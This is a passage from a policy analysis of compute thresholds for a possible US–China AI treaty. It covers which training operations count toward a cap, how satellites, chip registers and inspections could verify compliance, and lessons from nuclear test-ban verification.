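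MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Scaling laws do not settle the question, because prediction error is hard to translate into abilities and the laws assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It therefore set the limit below the compute used to train existing models that it considers safe. DeepSeek-R1, from China, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

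A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000. This is a reason for a higher cap, but MIRI decided not to give it much weight. MIRI set the lower line at 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for verifying an international agreement. Four gave no compute threshold, and the other four disagreed on what it should be. Those four were the MIRI draft and three 2025 plans, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

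| Proposal | Ban on training above | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24, except in the consortium | Evidence of safety required; no number given |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^23, joint laboratory only |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 | None |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 (post-training 10^23) | 10^22, approval and monitoring |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25, licence |
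| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25, licence |

The highest ban is a thousand times the lowest. Miotti proposed the lowest in 2023 and, with colleagues, the highest two years later. In 2023 he expected the cap to need changing as new techniques made models more powerful for the same compute, but that alone would call for a lower number. Aguirre's lower line is close to the compute outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its 2023 model, and his ban is a hundred times higher. MIRI and Aguirre set different levels mainly because they want different things from a cap. MIRI wants one that today's leading models would already exceed, while Aguirre's leaves room for considerably larger models.

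Five of the six proposed bans are at powers of ten, which supports the idea that negotiators would look there first. None is at 10^26, the number that American legislators keep using. If 10^26 were the obvious place for a ban, we might expect at least one of the six to use it.

The spread in proposed limits is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who proposed them were asking which level is safe, not trying to guess each other's answer. Schelling's subjects chose Grand Central Station when he asked where they would try to meet someone in New York, but they probably wouldn't have chosen it if he had asked for the nicest place in the city. Officials in Washington and Beijing who had to guess each other's number might well converge on 10^26 because it is in the laws, even if they thought it a poor measure of danger. The spread does show that the two governments cannot get the exponent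 from the experts. They would have to choose a familiar number or negotiate one.

### A number from Washington

If familiarity decides which power of ten to use, it matters where the number became familiar. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, an interim threshold that would apply until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions. The order doesn't explain the number, but it was probably chosen because the largest known models had taken somewhat more than 10^25 operations to train. The next power of ten was 10^26, so the government would learn about the coming generation of models without burdening existing ones.

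That is a sensible way to choose a reporting trigger, but it gives 10^26 no special meaning as a cap, because the number reflects how far a few companies, mostly American, had got by the autumn of 2023. In arms control, by contrast, the line between strategic and shorter-range missiles is 5,500 kilometres, which Troitskiy points out is roughly how far a missile must fly between Eurasia and North America. That distance is the same in both directions, and neither government chose it.

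The United States next used 10^26 in a rule aimed partly at China. In January 2025, a few days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. The department expected to refuse licences for China, among other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Although 10^26 is mostly a reporting threshold in Washington, Chinese officials could also remember it as the point above which the United States meant to keep its models from them.

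China could accept a limit even if the number came from the United States. Two American officers proposed the thirty-eighth parallel in August 1945, working in a hurry from a small map, and the Soviet Union accepted it as the line between the two occupation zones in Korea. The line was also on Soviet maps and gave Moscow something it wanted, so Moscow did not need to like its origin. Likewise, one government's familiarity with 10^26 would not stop the other from using it. Beijing would ask what it gains by stopping there, and the laboratory results on unequal payoffs suggest it would ask this first.

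If 10^26 suits the United States better, China also has a reason to look for another number, and there are several. The EU's 10^25 is just as round, has been in force longer than any of the American state laws, and comes from neither rival. That makes two prominent candidates, much like Lincoln and Washington in Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiment. The American figure may also change, since the federal bill would allow an official to raise it. The most useful step towards making 10^26 a shared limit would be for China to adopt it in a reporting rule of its own, which would show that Chinese officials can see it as more than an American number.

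## What has to be counted toward the number

If China did adopt a 10^26 rule, officials in Washington and Beijing could still mean different things by the number. Developers perform many operations outside the main training run, and the total depends on which ones are counted. For the limit to be clear, the two governments would have to agree on how to count as well as on the number.

Experts have no agreed standard for what to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text. They leave out earlier test runs and all later training. The laws count more than that, so a model that outsiders estimate at 7 × 10^25 operations could already be over a legal limit of 10^26.

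### One model, two totals

If the two governments agreed on a cap of 10^26 operations, a developer might pre-train a one-trillion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever led to good attempts. Part of the training text might be synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it. Writing text requires only the forward pass, at about two operations per parameter per token, so a second model of the same size would use about 2 × 10^25 operations to write ten trillion tokens, of which the developer might keep the best tenth.

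- Pre-training: 6 × 10^25
- Reinforcement learning: 3 × 10^25
- Synthetic data: 2 × 10^25
- Total: 1.1 × 10^26

This model exceeds the cap if all of its synthetic data counts. The total is 9 × 10^25 if none of the synthetic data counts, and 9.2 × 10^25 if only the tenth that the developer kept counts. The model is legal in both of those cases, so the parties can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it breaks the cap.

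### The disputed items

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning use the same arithmetic on the same chips as pre-training, and developers mostly do them to make a model better. That is a good reason to count them, and both the EU and California do. The argument against counting them is that much fine-tuning is small and only adapts a model to a narrow job. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that fine-tuning starts to matter at 14.4% of the original training compute, where performance rises by about 2%, and recommend counting it above 15%. In the example, reinforcement learning uses 50% as much compute as pre-training, so leaving it out would be hard to defend.

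Even if the United States and China agree to count reinforcement learning, they could still disagree about how much computation it used. The model makes many attempts at each task, and another model often grades them before the software adjusts any parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not require developers to count the computation used to train the grading model. They include no specific rule on running it, only a general one that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities.

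The count also continues for as long as a company keeps training the model. The Commission treats whatever a company does to its own model after pre-training, even after release, as work on the same model, and expects the company to keep tracking the total. California likewise adds later modifications to the original run. A model released at 9 × 10^25 that receives 5 × 10^24 of further training a year would reach 10^26 after two years. The company would then have to file a report under a reporting rule, but under a cap it would have to stop improving the model or train a new one from scratch.

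The European and American texts differ most plainly on synthetic data. Under the European Commission's rule, developers count the computation that generated it, including rejected samples. In the Commission's illustration, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count because the developer needed them to find the 10. The model in the example therefore comes to 1.1 × 10^26.

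There is an exemption for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. That is sensible for a company that collects its data from the web. Under a cap, though, it would give the developer in the example a way out. If the developer published the data, the total would fall to 9 × 10^25, with no change to the model. (The rival state could at least train on the same data.)

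The definition in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists the original training run and later modifications but does not mention synthetic data. A company could argue that generating the data comes before training and is not part of it. The state could answer that the list is only a minimum. The same dispute could arise in New York, which uses the same definition.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing earlier models in ways like this can save up to about ten times the compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, think that a standard that ignores the teacher's compute may achieve very little. Their example is DeepSeek-V3,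 a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. That figure leaves out the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3.

But there are reasons to leave teacher models out. One teacher may have dozens of students, and adding its full training compute to each student's total counts the same operations dozens of times. A developer who buys outputs from another company usually doesn't know how much compute that company's model took to train. And if a Chinese company trains on the outputs of an American model, the two governments would have to decide whose operations those were.

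According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models, but the final text of July 2025 exempts them. Lawyers disagree about how to read the final text. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm tells companies that the original model's compute does carry over to a distilled version, at least for deciding whether the EU's basic rules apply. Each reading has some support, because the Commission exempts the training of teachers but also treats what a company makes from its own model as the same model.

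Developers also reuse parameters directly, by merging models or by enlarging a small model and training it further. The European Commission counts the compute behind any parameters that go into a model, but it has a separate rule for when another developer trains the model further. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 2.5 × 10^25. B's work is 28% of A's, and the Commission normally regards B as the provider of a new model only if that share is above one third. If the EU's line were at 10^26, neither company would have to declare the resulting model, which took 1.15 × 10^26 operations. In California, B's total seems to include A's original run, which would put B over the state's line. California's vetoed 2024 bill instead used a fixed amount of 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

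Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to train models that anyone can download, since these give everybody the same starting point. They suggest still counting it if the developer itself released the model within about the previous six months, and they treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. These rules work for companies, but a government could have one laboratory publish a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and have another, with no formal tie to the first, continue training it. An agreement between states would have to count all the compute used to train a model, whichever laboratory did the training.

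Laboratories also abandon many runs. The Commission lets them leave out exploratory research and failed experiments that help the final model only through what people learn from them. This seems inconsistent with its treatment of rejected samples, since a laboratory that tries five approaches and keeps the best one gains from the selection in much the same way. It is also unclear how the exemption works when an AI system runs the experiments and applies the lessons. Casper and colleagues would count abandoned branches, because otherwise a developer could relabel much of a project as experiments. But if every failure counted, a laboratory with a messy research programme would reach the cap with a weaker model, and nobody could say exactly which experiments belonged to which model.

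Chips can do low-precision arithmetic, which uses shorter numbers and is faster but less exact. The Commission counts every floating-point operation once, whatever its precision, so a training run has the same total with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. But a chip typically performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so an inspector who works from chips and days has to know the precision first. American export controls on chips instead weight a chip's speed by the length of the numbers. The EU's threshold refers to floating-point operations, while California's covers integer operations as well. Heim advised the EU in 2024 to write just "operations", in case developers change the kind of arithmetic they use.

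### The rules side by side

The table compares the Commission's guidelines and California's statute with the standard that Casper and colleagues propose.

| Item | EU guidelines, 2025 | California's SB 53 | Casper and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Synthetic data | Counted, with rejected samples; public data exempt | Not mentioned | Counted; open data exempt |
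| Training the teacher model | Not counted | Not mentioned | Counted, unless the teacher is open |
| Parameters from earlier models | Counted; special rule for other companies' modifications | Original run counted | Counted, unless open |
| Abandoned runs | Not counted if they yield only lessons | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Safety testing | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not counted if it only reduces risk |

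These rules can produce very different totals. Suppose the synthetic data in the example came from a teacher model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and the laboratory abandoned a run of 10^25 operations during development.

| What goes into the total | Total | With a cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run only, as in most outside estimates | 6 × 10^25 | Allowed |
| Only the items that SB 53 names | 9 × 10^25 | Allowed |
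| EU rule, synthetic data published | 9 × 10^25 | Allowed |
| EU rule, synthetic data private | 1.1 × 10^26 | Forbidden |
| Everything, including the teacher and the abandoned run | 2 × 10^26 | Forbidden |

The widest counting rule gives a total more than three times that of the narrowest. The teacher model is under the cap, so under the narrower rules a laboratory could legally train the teacher and then the student. A state that applied the widest rule would have to halve the whole project to comply, while one that applied the narrowest could make it two thirds bigger, and both could sincerely believe they were keeping the agreement.

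Estimation error also affects the total, because the European Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A developer whose true total is 1.1 × 10^26 could therefore report 8.5 × 10^25 in good faith. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU and American schemes have both relied on self-reported figures. Developers are therefore the first to interpret an unclear rule, and they have the most to gain from a low total.

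### Whether a better definition is enough

The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that training compute is a good measure of risk, however it is counted. In her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she argued, as Ansari summarises it, that the link between the two is not stable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also objected that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training total. If she is right, two governments could agree on every item in the table and still have a poor measure of risk.

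Among her critics, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Casper and colleagues quote, defend compute because it correlates with risk and outsiders can check it. Heim notes that a cloud provider, for example, can add up a customer's usage without seeing the model's design or data. An inexact correlation with risk is good enough for the trigger they favour, but not for a cap.

Pistillo and Villalobos accept much of the objection and try to correct for it by adding the compute that a developer saved through reuse to the model's total. They estimate that enlarging an existing model saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger one from scratch. A developer who spends 8 × 10^25 operations this way therefore has the equivalent of a run of 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^26. They admit that such estimates come from experiments done for other purposes. That range could be precise enough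 for a regulator deciding whom to question, but two rivals would argue about it indefinitely, because the adjusted total is a guess at how many operations the developer would otherwise have needed rather than a count of those that took place.

Casper and colleagues propose a count closer to the compute physically used, including nearly everything upstream of the final model. They would make developers file an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. They also want a separate threshold for cost. Human-written data takes no compute but is expensive, so a developer who uses it in place of machine-written data to stay under the compute threshold moves closer to the cost threshold.

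This looks like the most promising basis for a shared rule, although Casper and colleagues had domestic regulation in mind. Itemised reports would show a rival how a laboratory makes its data and how much reinforcement learning it does, both of which companies work hard to hide. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports pose a security risk even when only a regulator reads them. They also expect grey areas to remain, and want regulators to revisit the standards every three or six months.

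Careful drafting can settle what counts toward the total and close most of the loopholes above. Hooker's objection still holds in part, because drafting cannot determine how much capability a given total produces, and every rule here leaves out the computation a model performs when people use it.

### Precise for experts or simple for leaders

The EU can manage with an open-ended rule. The Commission wrote that a complete list of what to count is not feasible because methods vary so much and change so fast. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on the law. In the meantime, companies have a reason to cooperate because the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The United States and China would have no such court. They could appoint a joint committee of experts, which could draft a good annex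 and keep it up to date.

But a breach has to mean something to people who have not read the annex. "They used gas" needs no explanation. "They trained a model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, or 9 × 10^25 if you accept that the synthetic data was public" would not persuade many presidents to abandon a treaty, and both sides would know it. Every exemption the experts add makes the total fairer to developers but also gives an accused state another way to dispute the accusation.

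The worst exemptions for a reciprocal limit are those that depend on why a laboratory ran a computation. The operations in a safety test look much like those in an experiment to improve the model, and Casper and colleagues concede that companies can pass off one as the other. A cruder rule would avoid having to determine a computation's purpose by counting every operation the hardware performs on a model from the start of pre-training, with no exemptions. This rule would be unfair in places, for instance by discouraging safety testing unless the parties added a flat allowance for it, but both governments could explain it in a sentence.

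Arms negotiators have made that kind of choice before. The New START treaty counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The parties knew this was inaccurate, but it saved them from counting the bombs assigned to each aircraft.

China has no published counting rule that negotiators would have to reconcile with the American ones. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a draft AI law, proposed by Chinese scholars in 2024, that would cover foundation models reaching "a certain level" of compute, parameters or use, but it gives no figure or counting method. The international proposals aren't much more developed, and in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison only the MIRI draft gives a separate number for post-training. With so little to undo, the two governments could start with a crude rule.

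If the two governments keep a complicated counting rule, their leaders will probably react only to a run that exceeds the limit under every way of counting. In the example, pre-training alone would have to exceed 10^26, and by then the widest total would be about 3.3 × 10^26. To hold the widest total to 10^26, the governments would have to set the limit at about 3 × 10^25 of pre-training instead of the round 10^26.

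## Whether each state could see the other cross the line

If the two governments agreed on a cap of 10^26 operations and on how to count them, each would still need to find out quickly whether the other had exceeded it. Speed matters because a state that secretly trains a larger model keeps the model after its rival finds out. Each government can collect some of the evidence alone, but the rest is inside the other side's data centres and company records, and the other side would have to grant access.

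### What a state can see alone

A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That much power needs transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images, and the site gives off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data centre now gets its power through buried lines.

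Satellites can find smaller sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt limit is based on one test of an image classifier, which found every data centre above that size and missed the few below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

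How much this matters depends on where the cap is. The table shows how long a single site would take to reach each total with its chips running at 40% of peak speed.

| H100 chips at one site | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months | Usually |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years | Hard to tell apart |
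| 100 | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years | No |

A site too small for satellites to pick out would need most of a year or longer to reach 10^26 operations, so a cap at that level does fairly well by this measure. Under a cap of 10^24, a site that looks like a supermarket could break the agreement in a month. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site, which is at the edge of visibility, could compute ten times as fast after five years and finish a run of 10^26 in a month.

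A government could also try to hide a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100s on the seabed, but large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, and the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables are easy to watch. Old mines would be easier to use, and ordinary industrial buildings easier still. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters draw similar amounts of power to data centres and a state could convert one. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they expect the larger ones to be difficult to hide.

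Chip sales provide a second check. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. If a tenth of those were gathered in one place, they could do 10^26 operations in a month.

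### A site is not a training run

Satellite images and sales records show that a country could train a model above the cap. It is harder to tell whether it has done so, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, run experiments or train ten smaller models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that outside observers can see the broad outlines of a state's investment in computing and electric power, but cannot reliably know what computations it runs.

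Suppose American analysts find a 130-megawatt site in China and somehow learn that it is training one large model. They would have to guess at several quantities, and the ranges here are only illustrative:

- The chips might be H100s or a type that does 1.6 times as much work per watt.
- They might achieve anywhere from 30% to 50% of their peak speed.
- The run might use half of the site or all of it.
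- It might last one month or three.

The run comes to between 4 × 10^25 operations, if every guess is at its lowest, and 6 × 10^26, if every guess is at its highest. The errors would probably partly cancel, and if they are independent, a more likely range is 7 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, or about a factor of two either way.

That error is small compared with the tenfold gap between 10^26 and 10^27, so the analysts could probably tell which of the two a run was closer to. But they could not confidently determine whether a run between about 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 was above or below a cap of 10^26, and a state that wanted the largest legal model would train in that range.

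Power use alone won't separate training from other heavy computing. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power-based methods would mistake other work, such as a climate simulation, for a training run. Classifiers that also use data from the chips and the network have recognised training with 95% accuracy, but the owners of those machines were not trying to fool them.

### What the other side would have to provide

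*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the computation a state declares is what the state claims, and checking that the state has not left any out. One method for the second task is compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much computation a data centre could have done over a period, for example from power meters, compare that with the total for the jobs its owner has declared, and ask about the difference. They can also rerun parts of the declared jobs to check that they took place.

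The estimate of how heavily the chips were used has to be very accurate. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s do 3.1 × 10^26 operations at 40% of peak and 2.3 × 10^26 at 30%. An inspector who cannot tell which percentage is right could miss 8 × 10^25 operations, which is most of a run at the cap. At a site five times larger, the inspector could miss several such runs.

The table below sets out the main methods. The judgements about readiness come mostly from Ansari and from Baker and colleagues.

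| Method | Needs the other state's help | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Large sites | In use |
| Customs and sales data | No | Roughly who has how many chips | In use |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Mostly | Hidden sites or false declarations | Soon, but results depend on people talking |
| Electricity company records | Yes | Large, steady loads | In use, but cannot identify training |
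| Cloud companies' billing records | Yes | Chip-hours for each customer | In use, but omit privately owned data centres |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Chips, wiring and equipment | Ready, but labour-intensive |
| Register of chips and their locations | Yes | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Near-term |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Yes | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs development |
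| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | Yes | Number of operations performed | Needs development |

The last two methods come closest to measuring what a cap limits. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would take another four years to spread widely enough. Checking a chip's location is easier. Trusted computers at known places send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A network of several dozen such computers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

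Baker and colleagues think that six largely independent layers of checks could eventually make states confident that others are complying. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance fairly soon. The layers that use chips and attached devices could probably be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of problems. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort, even if training spreads over many sites. Their plan involves installing special-purpose hardware in data centres and building a facility that both states trust to analyse the confidential records.

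*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper on network taps, outlines a device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, so the two states would not need to agree on a processor they both trust. The design covers only clusters that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the hardest part of verification. If the compute limit is lowered, they expect detection of these sites to fail before chip tracking or on-site monitoring does.

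Under a cap of 10^26 operations, each state could start with fairly good evidence about the other's large sites but rather poor evidence about what those sites compute. Better instruments could improve the evidence about computation, but only if both governments allowed them into the sites.

### Why states refuse inspectors

A state might refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections strong enough to prove compliance often reveal other things that a rival could use in a war or an arms race. They model a state that is considering whether to arm in secret. If it admits no inspectors, it will keep an agreement only if

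δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c.

S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, and G is what the state gains from having the new weapon rather than being caught and punished. Each attempt costs c and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. As before, δ is the weight on the next period.

With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 5 and c = 0.45, and a prize G of 30, the agreement holds when the rival has at least a 44% chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If G is 50, the chance must be at least 89%. If G is 60, even certain detection would not be enough. These figures are invented, but the pattern matters for AI because a state that expects a decisive lead from one large model has a very large G.

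Inspections raise τ, but they can also weaken the inspected state. Between the world wars, Britain, the United States and other naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could see them. Limits on air forces would have required inspections, since factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was protecting his life, because the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him.

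Each state could see the other's data centres more easily than the training runs inside them. To confirm that a run stayed under the cap, inspectors might need to see the chips, how they are connected, how busy they are and some of the work they are doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what else inspectors could learn in the process: how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises training.

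Daley argues that attempts to solve this problem can make it worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. Its rival then becomes less sure that the government is complying, and the rival's politicians who dislike the agreement demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that can find a hidden training run in power records can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them. The inspected state must also consider what future software might extract from records its rival has kept.

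Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should report compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected and passed on. He says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined government. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections, and at one factory inspectors could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

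That sensor only had to distinguish two types of missile. A compute monitor would have to add up operations over months and decide which of them belonged to the same model, so it would have to collect much more information about the work. A neutral inspectorate could keep the details from both governments, but Coe and Vaynman note that each government would have to trust it to report violations and to keep the other side's spies out.

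### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* reports that the Soviets offered three inspections a year in August 1960, in reply to an American suggestion of 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send spies. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted inspections again in December 1962. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but the Soviets would still allow only two or three.

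In April 1963 the Americans and the British reportedly proposed a different formula, a single total of inspections to cover seven years. Sources believed the total was 30, or slightly more than four a year, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in the Papers Past newspaper archive. That proposal did not produce agreement either.

Three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt the government could live with, as Daley points out, not calculations by seismologists. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a US State Department history, records that Kennedy's administration disagreed about how many inspections it needed. The two sides also disagreed over procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise on five might not have saved the ban. They finally left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need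 for inspections, and agreed on the rest in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

A compute cap would raise the same kind of question. Technical experts can estimate the chance of detecting a hidden run of 2 × 10^26 operations within three months, but they cannot say whether a 70% chance is good enough. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat, and Daley expects some of them to present political objections as engineering requirements.

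### The 150-kiloton ceiling

The closest precedent for a compute cap may be the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Like a compute cap, that limit was one point on a continuous scale. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a negotiator recalls expecting 100, 200 or 300. Van der Vink and Paine write in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 and that President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His Secretary of State then raised the figure to 150 because the Defense Secretary would accept nothing lower.

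Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of that size, but estimating its exact yield was harder. American analysts measured the strength of the waves and used a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction,

where M is the seismic magnitude and q the yield in kilotons. They had derived A and B from American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. A Soviet test therefore looked larger than an American one of the same yield unless analysts corrected for the difference. They had known this since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

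The measurements also had random error. At the accuracy American analysts claimed, 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, about the same relative error as in the illustrative estimate of a training run above.

After both sides began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. The following year an American scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed these accusations to a failure to allow properly for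 geology.

Officials also misrepresented the random error. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. A 300-kiloton test had about a one in 40 chance of reading 150 or less, and the same chance of reading above 600, so a state that cheated could not count on the error to hide it. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. They supported such a ban, but a 1988 study by Congress's technology office also found no technical basis for the charges.

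The treaty required each side to give the other the true yields of two tests from each distinct part of its test sites, which would have shown how large the bias was. But the exchange depended on ratification, the United States did not ratify, and the two sides did not trade the data until June 1988. That year they also measured each other's tests on site. The Americans preferred a method that uses a cable in a nearby hole to track the shock wave. According to press reports, this method put the yield of the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The US government said the test had complied.

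In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new rules that allowed on-site measurement of nuclear tests above 50 kilotons and inspection of those above 35. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) reported that better calibration had lowered the estimated yields of past Soviet tests. It ruled out any major violation and found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

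Both countries said throughout that they were keeping the limit, although neither could prove it to the other. This is encouraging for a compute cap, but the two countries gave up little by accepting the limit. They had tested larger warheads before it took effect, and the Senate committee's experts could think of no reason why the Soviets would want to exceed it slightly. The treaty also provided for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations might matter as little as a slight breach of the treaty. If so, the two governments could agree to overlook small excesses and concentrate their monitoring on runs several times over the cap.

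The two states could reduce random error by combining independent methods of estimation. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is e^(ln K / √Z), so two methods each accurate to a factor of two have a combined factor of 1.6, and three have 1.5. Combining methods does not remove an error they all share, as the dispute over Soviet geology showed. For compute, a shared error could come from a wrong assumption about how efficiently the other side's chips work. To correct it, American and Chinese engineers could run the same known training job at a site in each country while the other side measured the power.

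## Training spread over many sites

Running a known job in both countries would help analysts estimate the compute of one site at a time, but a developer can split a training run across several sites. "Distributed training" can refer to at least three arrangements, each with a different effect on a limit between two states.

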